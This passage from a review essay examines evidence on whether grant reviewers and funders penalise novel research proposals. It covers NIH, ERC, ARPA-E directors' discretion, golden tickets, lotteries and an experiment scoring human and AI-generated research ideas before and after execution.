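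A novelty penalty that arises in the reviewers' meeting is easier to remove than one already present in every reviewer's score. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, following the reviewers' average scores would have removed it.

### When reviewers can see the results

Reviewers treat finished work differently. A study of 49 journals by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found no bias against novel papers. Renewal at NIH falls between a first application and a journal submission, because the panel judges a plan for new research but can also see several years of papers from the previous one. It is therefore less surprising that renewal panels reward novelty, since a novel idea that worked has produced publications by then.

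Most of the findings would fit together if reviewers penalize novelty more when judging proposed work than when judging results. Panels at the ERC and in SINERGIA judged proposed work, and novel applicants did worse. NIH's renewal panels and the journals judged at least some results, and novel work did as well as other work or better. Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts roughly this difference. But the comparison mixes countries, fields and ways of measuring novelty, and no study has followed the same ideas through a first application, a renewal and publication. A fair test would need a funder to release records that cover all three stages.

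### Ideas that never reach a funder

Data on funded proposals alone can mislead. Suppose a funder awards 10 grants to novel proposals and 20 to conventional ones. If it received 100 proposals of each kind, the novel ones had half the chance of being funded. But the same list of grants could come from 50 novel proposals and 100 conventional ones, in which case both kinds had the same chance. This ambiguity is the main weakness of the NIH studies, and it is why the smaller European and company datasets are so valuable.

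Even complete records of applications omit the ideas that scientists never submitted. If scientists know that reviewers are biased against novelty, they may submit only the bold ideas they can defend best, and these may succeed as often as ordinary proposals. The records would then show no penalty, because scientists had already adapted to it. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that students who train in NIH-funded laboratories may learn to prefer safer subjects.

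The evidence on who applies leaves unclear how common such self-censorship is. Ayoubi and colleagues compared applicants to Switzerland's SINERGIA programme with 15,121 scientists who had not applied. Novel scientists made up 17 per cent of applicants' yearly records and 5 per cent of non-applicants'. Most of this gap reflects the applicants' longer careers and publication lists, but after controlling for these, novel scientists were still about 15 per cent more likely to apply. A French study by Lanoë, summarised by Franzoni and Veugelers, also found that people with a history of novel work were more likely to apply for funding from programmes aimed at new areas.

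Scientists who do novel work, then, do not seem to avoid applying. But they may leave their boldest ideas out of their applications, and data on the scientists themselves cannot show this. The ERC's applicants are also less adventurous than its call for high-risk, high-gain research might suggest. Almost 4 per cent of their papers were among the most cited 1 per cent in the world, but only 1.01 per cent were among the most novel 1 per cent, almost exactly the world average.

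Veugelers and colleagues also followed applicants for up to five years after the decision. Early-career scientists rejected at the second stage became less likely to produce highly novel papers, while those who won grants produced them at about the same rate as before or slightly more often. The researchers cautiously suggest that rejected applicants who expected to apply again learned that risky research is not rewarded. Losing the grant may also have left them without the money or job security to attempt unusual work. Either way, rejection appears to reduce novel research beyond the project that the panel turned down.

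Fast Grants, a programme that gave quick awards for COVID-19 research, surveyed the scientists it had supported. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if they did not have to meet funding agencies' demands. The changes included more ambitious programmes, new topics and tests of hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

The figure is good evidence that grant rules influence what these scientists do, but it does not measure how much bold research is lost, as is often assumed, and it is weak evidence of what science would gain from looser rules. The respondents had all sought and won money from a programme designed as an alternative to ordinary grants, so they may have been unusually impatient with the usual system. They were also answering a hypothetical question, and it is easy to say that one would be more ambitious. Even those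 who did change their research would not necessarily choose something novel. Some might return to an old interest that no current call covers, or spend longer on the project they already have. The answers also do not separate fear of conservative reviewers from other demands, such as a fixed list of topics.

### Agreements and clashes

The studies' findings are most consistent on extremes of novelty and on newcomers, but they differ on whether novelty in general is a handicap and where any penalty arises.

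| Question | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does novelty lower the chance of funding? | Veugelers and colleagues and Ayoubi and colleagues, for applicants with novel papers; the Novo Nordisk study, for novel proposals | Azoulay and Greenblatt, for NIH renewals |
| Do funders prefer moderate novelty to extreme novelty? | Criscuolo and colleagues; Packalen and Bhattacharya, for the age of ideas | None of these studies |
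| Do newcomers pay more? | Veugelers and colleagues, for novelty; Azoulay and Greenblatt, for risk | None of these studies |
| Do reviewers penalise novelty before they meet? | The medical school experiment | The Novo Nordisk study |
| Does the system discourage novel work before anyone reviews it? | Veugelers and colleagues, for rejected juniors; the Fast Grants survey | Ayoubi and colleagues, for the decision to apply |

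## How novel and rejected work turned out

If reviewers undervalue novelty, novel projects should turn out better than conventional ones that received the same score. Nobody appears to have run this test in full. It requires a measure of novelty, a review score and a later result for every proposal, and the available datasets usually lack at least one.

Nobody appears to have run this test in full. It requires a measure of novelty, a review score and a later result for every proposal, and the available datasets usually lack at least one.

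### Why averages can hide the case for novelty

People who want funders to support more novel research argue that a few novel projects succeed well enough to make up for the rest. They rarely argue that the typical novel project does better. Suppose that 100 conventional papers receive 20 citations each, while 95 novel papers receive 10 each and another five receive 210 each. Both groups average 20. The typical novel paper receives half as many citations as the typical conventional one, but the five most cited papers are all novel. A funder that cares about total citations has no reason to prefer either group, and one that mainly wants breakthroughs should prefer the novel one.

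A small study could easily miss this. A researcher who followed 20 novel papers with these odds would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no big success, and in that case would conclude that novel work is half as good. Analysts who take the logarithm of citations to stop a few famous papers from dominating would also rate the novel group much lower, as if its papers had earned about 12 citations each.

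Research on published papers suggests that novel work has more uneven results. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) summarise two of the main studies in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) found that influential papers often add a few unusual pairings of journals to an otherwise conventional reference list. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) looked for pairings that no earlier paper had made. They found that highly novel papers could have large long-run gains, but recognition came late and citations were less certain.

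Uzzi and colleagues found that influential papers tend to be mostly conventional with some unusual elements. If this pattern holds, it partly supports the reviewers at the medical school and the engineering company, who favored moderately novel proposals over very conventional or very novel ones.

Anyone who checks results after three or five years, whether to criticise reviewers or defend them, will record some slow successes as failures. But studies of papers also have a bias in novelty's favour, because they leave out projects that never produced a paper. If a third of the novel projects in the example had produced no paper and every conventional one had produced one, the novel group's average would fall from 20 citations per paper to about 13 per project.

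### Results among funded projects

Grant records include some of the failures that studies of papers leave out. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that NIH penalises risk too heavily, based partly on the extra patent citations that risky grants earned once renewed. If risky projects must meet a higher standard, those that get through should be better than the safe ones.

However, risky winners can do better on average even when reviewers hold every project to the same standard. Suppose three safe projects are worth 4, 5 and 6 units, three risky ones are worth 2, 5 and 8, and reviewers judge all six perfectly. If they fund every project worth at least 5, two of each kind will win. The safe winners will average 5.5 and the risky winners 6.5, although nobody has penalised risk. To detect whether risky projects faced a higher standard, researchers would have to compare the safe and risky grants that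 only just won renewal. The patent result also concerns risk, not novelty.

Gao and colleagues studied novelty in education research by linking 8,715 NSF awards made between 1990 and 2020 to 84,519 papers by the recipients. They counted a proposal as novel if its title and abstract differed greatly in meaning from those of earlier awards in the same NSF division. They compared scholars who had won an award with scholars who would win one later, and tested whether the change after an award depended on the proposal's novelty.

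They ran this test in four divisions for three outcomes: papers per year, citations per paper and the citation rates of the journals that published the papers. Only one of the 12 results was distinguishable from zero. In the division that funds research on learning, more novel projects had fewer citations per paper. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 46 per cent of the time.

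When Gao and colleagues instead compared the most novel 30 per cent of projects with the least novel 30 per cent, the novel group generally did better in three of the four divisions. One of these was the division for research on learning, where this comparison linked novelty to more citations and the earlier analysis linked it to fewer. The comparison leaves out the middle 40 per cent of projects and might pick up a benefit that appears only at the extremes, but the conflict is a reason not to trust either result very far.

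The education data are also poorly suited to finding rare successes. Citations per paper is an average, so it can obscure a single highly cited paper. The researchers also excluded scholars with two or more NSF grants, who may include some of the most successful. They had no review scores, so they could not compare novel and conventional projects that reviewers had rated equally.

### What review scores predict

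Reviewers can be right to mark down novel proposals only if they can foresee results to some extent. The largest study of whether they can, by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), covers 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year and whose applicants had similar records. Grants that scored about 10 percentile points worse led to 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents.

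Scores were even better at predicting the most successful papers. A score worse by the same amount was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent. This is evidence that reviewers can recognise potential breakthroughs, although it covers only projects that NIH funded.

The exception was the roughly 1 per cent of grants with scores worse than the 50th percentile, which NIH staff had presumably funded out of order. Among these, worse scores went with more citations. Li and Agha infer that staff picked out applications that were better than their scores suggested.

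Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH rarely funded worse ones by the time they wrote. Within that range, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more cited half would have a better score than one picked at random from the less cited half only 54 per cent of the time. Among grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17 per cent earned no citations.

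The two analyses are compatible. Fang and colleagues estimated that a grant received nearly 10 fewer citations for each percentile point worse it scored, without adjusting for the year of the award. At that rate, a gap of 10 points would mean a difference of almost 100 citations on average. But citations vary far more than that for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's data. Scores can therefore help an agency that funds thousands of grants raise the average citations of its grants, and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good applications.

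Other studies that Wang reviews also found that review scores predicted results only weakly. Scores for 6,873 grants at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute were barely better than chance at identifying which would produce a paper in the most cited tenth. An Australian study by Graves and colleagues simulated drawing different reviewers for 2,705 applications. It found that 59 per cent of the 620 funded applications would sometimes have lost, and only 9 per cent of all applications would have won every time. If scores near the funding line are this noisy, even a small penalty for novelty can decide whether an application is funded.

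Studies of funded grants may understate reviewers' ability, because they leave out most of the applications that reviewers thought were bad. Scores might separate good applications from bad ones very well and still do little to predict which funded grants succeed.

Scores could predict results and still be unfair to novel work. If reviewers took one point off every novel proposal regardless of merit, proposals with better scores would still tend to have better results within both the novel and conventional groups. Neither Li and Agha nor Fang and colleagues measured novelty, so they could not detect such a deduction. Researchers could look for one using the Novo Nordisk Foundation's records, which contain both scores and a measure of novelty. They could follow up the funded proposals and compare the results of novel and conventional ones with the same score.

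### Grants that would normally have lost

Funders seldom learn what rejected projects would have achieved, but the 2009 economic stimulus gave NIH the money to fund some of them. Wang describes a study by Danthi and colleagues of NIH's heart institute, which funded 165 R01 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded, alongside 458 that met it. The additional grants were shorter and smaller, but their citation impact per million dollars spent was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others.

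The lack of a clear difference does not prove the two groups were equally good, especially as one had only 165 grants. Dividing by cost may also have favoured the additional grants. Wang cites a study of another funder where larger awards did not bring more citations. If the same was true at the heart institute, small grants would look efficient whatever their quality.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared projects across NIH funded from the regular budget with those funded by the stimulus. The regular projects, which were chosen by the usual selection, produced more papers each, and the papers had more impact. This comparison may have the opposite bias, because a short, small grant will usually produce fewer papers than a long, large one. Park and colleagues say their results contrast starkly with the common criticism that NIH is extremely risk-averse.

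The stimulus evidence suggests that projects just below the funding line are not much worse than those just above it, and may be about as good value for money. It does not show that reviewers undervalue novel projects, because an application can miss the line for many reasons. Still, if novel proposals often miss it narrowly, a funder that accepted more of them would probably lose little value.

### Scoring ideas before and after the work

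Two linked experiments come closer to the ideal test, because reviewers scored the same ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to propose new ways of prompting large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They had one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write proposals on the same topics. They converted all the proposals to a common style and asked 79 researchers to review them without knowing which ones people had written. On average, the reviewers rated the AI proposals 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.8.

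These reviewers did not seem to dislike novelty. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10). This looks like the reverse of the medical school result, but that study measured novelty by keywords. Here the same person judged a proposal's novelty and its overall quality, so anyone who liked a proposal may have given it high marks for both.

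In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea on one of them and spent about 100 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers scored the resulting short papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

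| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' overall scores fell by 2.0 points and the human ideas' by 0.6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas ended with lower scores than the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 ideas, these final gaps could be due to chance.

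Reviewers of the original proposals had to imagine the results, and some assumed the experiments would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Some of the plans were also impractical. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. A reviewer was impressed by another proposal's plan to study native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas, though excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

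This is the strongest evidence that a discount for novelty can be rational. The AI ideas looked more original than the human ones, and reviewers overrated them more. To predict the final gap between the groups, reviewers would have had to score the AI ideas about 1.3 points lower relative to the human ones. A grant reviewer who has often seen original-sounding plans disappoint has good reason to be sceptical of the next one.

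However, the experiment compared human ideas with AI ideas, not more novel ideas with less novel ones. The groups differed in ways other than novelty, and the AI ideas' scores may have fallen further because their experiments were less realistic. The novelty score of the human ideas barely changed after the work was done, so on average reviewers had not overestimated the originality of human proposals.

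Comparing ideas within each group would help, but the early scores were too unreliable. Overall scores before and after the work correlated at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. When early scores are mostly noise, the highest-scoring ideas tend to fall furthest, whether or not they are novel. This noise cannot easily explain the gap between the two groups, since it should largely average out and Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random.

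### How far AI ideas can stand in for human proposals

The way Si and colleagues selected the AI ideas may have made those ideas especially likely to disappoint. The model generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The researchers then picked the best with a ranking tool, which they had chosen because it was good at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones. The AI ideas were therefore selected for resembling work that reviewers approve of. Scientists also try to please reviewers, but they have a reason to drop ideas they privately doubt, because they would have to spend years on a project if it were funded.

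The human ideas also differed from typical grant proposals. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked their submissions in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. Grant applicants usually have longer to prepare and may have early results to show. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) warns that differences between human and AI writing matter more when one is used in place of the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a 2024 model and far weaker than those available in late 2026, so the size of its fall is a poor guide to ideas from current models.

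The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers can be too easily impressed by a novel-sounding plan, but weak evidence about how much to discount a scientist's considered proposal. It also could not test the argument from rare successes, because the projects were small enough to finish within three months and reviewers could give a paper no more than 10 points. If one of the 24 AI ideas had led to a breakthrough and received a perfect score, the AI group's overall average would have risen by less than 0.3 points, about half the gap between it and the average for human ideas.

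## Programmes in which one person can decide

If reviewers undervalue novel work, a funder that wants more of it needs another way to choose projects. Critics of committees often propose letting one person decide, either a member of the funder's staff or a reviewer who can override the rest of the panel. Government agencies, foundations and venture capital firms have tried this, but few have kept the records that would show whether one person chose better than a committee.

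### Programme directors at ARPA-E

The best records come from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which has funded high-risk energy technology for the US government since 2009. Its model is DARPA, the defence research agency, whose managers can fund projects without outside review. ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Each director sets a technical target, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals to meet it. Outside experts review the full proposals, and applicants can reply to the reviews. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

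Directors therefore choose the topic as well as the winners. An idea that does not serve the target has no chance of funding in that programme, however adventurous the director is.

ARPA-E collects reviews that its directors are free to ignore, so researchers can compare the projects directors funded with those that would have been funded on review scores alone. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) makes this comparison for 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. Each proposal had about three reviews, on a five-point scale where 5 was best, and directors selected 31 per cent of the proposals.

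Goldstein and Kearney compared the winners in each programme with the same number of proposals with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent fell outside that top group and would have been rejected under a strict ranking. If directors had ignored reviewers' judgements of quality, the figure would have been about 69 per cent, the overall rejection rate. Some of these projects probably missed the cutoff narrowly, since small differences between three reviewers can move a proposal across it, but others were not close, and a few won despite very low scores.

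Among proposals with the same average score, directors favoured those that divided reviewers. A one-point increase in the standard deviation of a proposal's scores was associated with a chance of selection 14 percentage points higher. Proposals typically differed by about half a point on this measure, so the usual effect was nearer 6 percentage points. This estimate is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews.

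There is stronger evidence that directors looked for a champion, meaning a reviewer who was enthusiastic about a proposal even if another was hostile. When the researchers considered a proposal's highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest raised the proposal's chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest made no detectable difference.

The directors may have had good reasons for their choices other than a taste for controversy. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that directors sometimes weighted a review by what they knew of the reviewer, and might discount someone who worked far from the subject or always gave low scores. Directors also saw every proposal, while the typical reviewer read six, so they could choose projects that worked well together and back several different routes to the same target. A director might therefore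 turn down a high-scoring proposal because they had already chosen one like it.

### Did the directors favour novelty?

Goldstein and Kearney had no keyword measure of novelty, so they counted how often reviewers used each of 15 adjectives. Among proposals with the same average score, one that every reviewer called "creative" was 38 percentage points more likely to win than one that no reviewer called creative. If one reviewer in three used the word, the implied advantage is about 13 points.

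That is weak evidence of a preference for novelty. Only 2 per cent of reviews used the word "creative". Among 15 unrelated words, at least one is more likely than not to appear to matter by chance, although the estimate for "creative" was nearly three times its standard error. The word "novel" appeared in 21 per cent of reviews and made no detectable difference to selection. Nor did "innovative", "new" or "risky" once average scores were equal.

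The directors may have had little novelty penalty to correct. Reviews that described a proposal as risky, ambitious or innovative had better scores than other reviews, and reviews that used "novel" had about the same scores as the rest. Reviewers may have saved these words for proposals they already liked. They may also have scored high-risk ideas better because ARPA-E had advertised for them.

### How the disputed projects turned out

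Goldstein and Kearney also checked what the 165 projects had produced by the end of 2015 or soon after. They compared projects in the same programme, led by the same type of organisation and with similar initial budgets. The table gives differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. "Commercial progress" includes private investment, new companies, products and further government partnerships.

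| Result | All projects | Projects with a low average score | Projects with a poor lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 (7.6) | −2.3 (8.6) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 (11.6) | −14.0 (6.6) |
| Commercial progress | 32% | +3.1 (8.5) | +0.8 (7.5) |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 (7.1) | −10.9 (6.2) |

Projects that would have been rejected on their average score did about as well as the others. The comparison is too small to show that the two groups were equal, since the true gap in patent applications could be 20 points in either direction.

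The last column covers projects that would not have been funded if ARPA-E had ranked each programme's proposals by their lowest score alone. They were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to lead to a patent application. This could be chance, since it is one of 15 comparisons. But directors gave the lowest score almost no weight, and the result suggests that some of the reviewers who gave the lowest scores may have noticed a real problem.

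Similar results for high-scoring and low-scoring projects would not prove that directors chose well. If reviewers' scores were unrelated to later success, low-scoring projects would do as well as the others even if directors had chosen them at random. To measure the directors' skill, researchers would also need to know what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. Directors also managed the projects they chose, so they may have given the low-scoring ones more help. And six years is too short for the rare transformation of the energy system that ARPA-E exists to produce.

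### Discretion that staff do not use

Goldstein and Kearney point out that ARPA-E's directors could have used their freedom to fund whatever the reviewers liked best. They attribute the directors' bolder choices to deliberate encouragement from the agency. ARPA-E directors also have no long career at the agency to protect.

NSF's experience shows that people given the authority to fund research on their own may make little use of it. For many years, its programme officers could award small grants for exploratory research without sending the proposals to outside reviewers. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes*, studied these grants from 1990 to 2006. Using citations, interviews and a survey, they concluded that the scheme had been highly successful in supporting work with transformative results. Yet programme officers spent only about 0.6 per cent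 of the agency's funds on these grants, although the rules allowed up to 5 per cent.

The evaluation could not show what panels would have achieved with the same money, and scientists who received a grant have some reason to describe their results favourably. Its finding that staff made little use of the scheme is harder to dispute. Programme officers may have feared blame for an unreviewed failure, or found that a small grant took nearly as much work as a large one. A funder that hopes to support unusual work by giving staff discretion would need to find out which explanation is right.

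NSF now plans to expand this kind of funding. In the memorandum *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting head announced more short grants with applications of a few pages and quick decisions (Stone, 2026). These build on EAGER, which replaced the earlier exploratory grants.

### Champions in venture capital

*Catching Outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) documents that investment committees at major venture capital firms will make an early-stage investment if a single partner champions it, but require a majority for later-stage investments. The firms say they use the early-stage rule to catch outliers, the rare companies that pay for all the failures.

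This makes sense because an early investment is small and the firm can lose only what it put in, while a great success may return many times that amount. In the earlier example of three readers, letting any one of them approve a proposal was worthwhile only if a good project gained more than about five times what a bad one lost. Early-stage investors expect at least that much from their successes. By the later stage, the sums are larger and a committee has more evidence to examine.

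The firms' behaviour shows what experienced investors believe, but not whether the rule earns them more money. Partners also have incentives that grant reviewers lack. A partner usually shares in the profits of a successful deal and has to answer to colleagues for a failed one. A reviewer who backs a stranger's proposal gains little if it succeeds and may never hear about it if it fails.

Research funders could still copy the sequence by letting one person award a small grant for a first experiment, then asking a committee to decide on the larger grant that follows. If Gross and Bergstrom's model is right, having some results to judge should make the committee less hostile to a novel idea.

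### Golden tickets in practice

A golden ticket lets an ordinary reviewer decide alone to fund a proposal, usually once in each round. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, expects reviewers to use it for promising work that is risky, innovative or niche.

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used golden tickets since 2017. Its Villum Experiment programme supports untested ideas in the technical and natural sciences. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, reviewers score the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and each has one "decisive vote" for a proposal they find particularly promising. The foundation ranks the proposals by score, taking these votes into account. Its staff and a scientific working group then check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants for the right expertise, and the board makes the grants. Aarhus University reports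 that one round funded 52 of 319 applications, about 16 per cent.

A decisive vote does not quite guarantee funding. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* says that the board will give its highest priority to a proposal that receives one, and the foundation said in another description of the programme that the board would need strong arguments to reject such a proposal.

Nobody has yet shown whether the votes pick out better research. In a 2026 study described by Wang, Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys to examine how the programme's grant holders perceived risk. Kjær and Høg also interviewed grant holders for *Fun and less fun funding* (2023). Without prompting, the grant holders contrasted the "fun" of working under the Villum grant with "less fun" ordinary grants, and said that the Villum grant's conditions felt less intrusive.

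Those interviews cover the period after the award, which the decisive vote does not affect. Villum also combined the vote with anonymous proposals, independent scoring and a request for high-risk ideas, so if the programme funded unusually original work, any of these could be the reason. To isolate the effect of the vote, the foundation would have to compare projects that won because of it with similar projects that won on their scores.

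### Whether NSF's trials have begun

In the United States, there have been more announcements about golden tickets than published evidence on them. NSF's technology directorate described the idea in 2023, and NSF signed an agreement with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to design experiments in research funding. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* says the two organisations later launched a private golden-ticket experiment and might not publish the results. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* describes a pilot in the technology directorate as already under way.

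The proposed agency-wide trials appear not to have started. NSF mentioned golden tickets in its 2027 budget request, and Stone wrote in a September 2026 memorandum that the agency "will experiment" with them. In October, NSF was still setting up its Office of Metascience, which will study new ways of reviewing and funding research, and had not advertised for someone to lead it. In *Office of Metascience*, NSF promises to share experiments and findings publicly, which would be an improvement on a private pilot.

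### A test on rejected conference papers

Wang tested whether lone supporters know something that isn't reflected in the average score. The data were 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of both accepted and rejected papers.

Wang asked which papers the conference should have added, given a fixed number of extra places. In the main comparison, the extra places equalled 10 per cent of each year's accepted papers, or 686 in all. Wang filled them using several rules and compared the chosen papers' citations over the next two years. A paper at the 60th citation percentile had more citations than about 60 per cent of all papers submitted that year.

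To measure lone support, Wang took the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, then removed the part predictable from the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper ranked high on this measure if one reviewer was much keener than the others. The table compares each rule with a random draw from the rejected papers.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
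|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher (interval 4.35 to 11.09) than those chosen by lone support. Papers chosen by lone support did about as well as those chosen by lottery. Wang treated differences of less than 5 points as too small to matter, and the result met this standard with 686 places but not with half as many.

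The 7.75-point gap mainly shows that average scores contain useful information, because Wang's measure of lone support deliberately leaves the average out. In a more important comparison, Wang matched 698 pairs of rejected papers from the same year that had equal averages and equal numbers of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score above the estimated acceptance threshold and the other had none. The papers with a supporter ranked only 0.17 points higher, with an interval of −2.60 to 2.76, so knowing that somebody wanted to accept a paper added nothing detectable to knowing its average.

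In practice, a reviewer might use a golden ticket on the proposal they scored highest. This would be closer to choosing by the highest single score, which did nearly as well as choosing by the average, but largely because a high score raises the average. After Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score did no better than the lottery.

### What the conference papers leave open

Wang's results weaken the simplest argument for golden tickets, but they do not settle whether a funder should use them. Their main limitation is in measuring rare successes, which are the usual reason for wanting a golden ticket. A paper at the 99th citation percentile can rise by less than one point, even with a hundred times as many citations. A rule that selected a few extraordinary papers and many poor ones could therefore look no better than a lottery.

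Wang also had to infer support from scores, because the conference did not give reviewers tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket might think harder about where to use it, and might know things that a score does not capture. Some lone high scores probably came from reviewers who score every paper generously, and Wang could not identify them because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for each paper. A real ticket would force such a reviewer to choose one favourite.

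The outcome data are also incomplete, because Wang could find citation records for only 69.8 per cent of the rejected papers. The ranking of the rules stayed the same under three different assumptions about the missing papers, but if lone supporters were right mainly about those papers, the study would not show it.

The most important limitation for funders is that the reviewers judged finished research, which could still be published elsewhere if the conference rejected it. A scientist whose grant application fails may never do the work, so the study cannot show what difference funding a proposal would have made. It also did not measure novelty, so support from only one reviewer might still be informative for the most novel papers.

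Evidence from actual grants is sparse and no more encouraging. Wang cites a study by Barnett and colleagues of 227 funded projects, which found no link between reviewers' disagreement and later citations. The study did not include rejected applications that one reviewer admired and several criticised, which are the ones a golden ticket is meant to fund.

### Lotteries as a benchmark

A lottery is a useful benchmark for any rule based on personal judgement. If a champion's choices do no better than a random draw, the funder takes on the risks of favouritism without any benefit. Wang's lottery was easy to beat because it drew from every eligible rejected paper, whereas funders that use lotteries usually draw only from applications that have passed a quality check.

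The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses random allocation in one of its schemes, and Wang reports that applicants supported it by about two to one. Scientists elsewhere tend to reject a pure lottery but accept one after peer review has removed the weaker applications. There is some reason to accept it, because close rankings already depend partly on luck. In an earlier study that Wang cites, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the funding line between 9 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on which two reviewers had read it.

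A lottery after peer review helps a novel proposal only if it scores well enough to enter the draw. Reviewers in the medical school experiment generally marked down the most novel ideas, so such a lottery would have done little for them.

Villum put its lottery at the beginning instead. In 2025 it received 1,207 expressions of interest and drew 350 at random to go forward as full proposals. It computed the draw from the titles so that applicants could check the result. The foundation wanted to spare scientists from writing proposals with little chance and to limit how much reviewers had to read. Limiting the reading may also help novel ideas, since panels at the engineering company studied by Criscuolo and colleagues became more conservative as their workload grew. The lottery gave unusual and routine ideas the same chance, but it eliminated 71 per cent of them regardless of quality.

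### Favouritism, narrow taste and accountability

The person best able to judge an unusual proposal often works on the same subject and may want that subject to prosper. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) measured both the knowledge and the bias of such reviewers at NIH. Li counted a panel member as close to an applicant's work if the member had cited it. Permanent panel members had more influence than temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants whose work had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members.

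Li also estimated the quality of rejected applications. NIH applicants often have much of the work under way before they apply, so Li looked for papers on the same subject that came out too soon after the review for the grant to have paid for them. Li found that reviewers were biased in favour of work in their own area, but were also better at telling good applications from bad ones there. On balance, their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. A rule excluding everyone with an interest in the subject could therefore have made NIH's decisions worse.

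This balance might not hold for a single grantor. On Li's panels, a biased member had one vote among many, and colleagues from other areas could object. A grantor who decides alone has the same knowledge and bias, with nobody to offset either. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell a grantor who sees value in a neglected subject from one who is helping friends, because both will fund people they know in a field that others ignore. ARPA-E deals with the clearest cases by giving a proposal to a different director if the first has a conflict of interest.

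An honest decision-maker can still have narrow tastes. Some ARPA-E directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred all their projects to be high-risk. An applicant's chances may therefore depend on who holds the post that year. Three-year terms limit how long one person's preferences dominate, but they may also leave a slow project without the director who backed it. Appointing several grantors, as some AI alignment funders do through regranting, reduces the dependence on any one person only if the grantors' tastes differ.

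Accountability is a larger concern for public money. Goldstein and Kearney note that defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence, and that funders who pass over the highest-scoring proposals can face complaints about fairness. Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reports that researchers fear NSF's plans will threaten peer review and lead to political interference in grants. Mary Feeney, a former NSF programme director, supported a metascience office but said that it had to be "independent and trusted". A programme officer with the discretion to fund unpopular ideas could also use it to follow political instructions.

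Keeping outside reviews on record is an easy safeguard. Researchers could study ARPA-E's decisions because the agency had recorded what reviewers thought of every full proposal, including those its directors rejected. NIH's own laboratories give scientists long-term money and considerable freedom to take risks, but Azoulay and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to judge whether this works because so little is known about how the laboratories allocate money and effort.

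### Tolerance of failure

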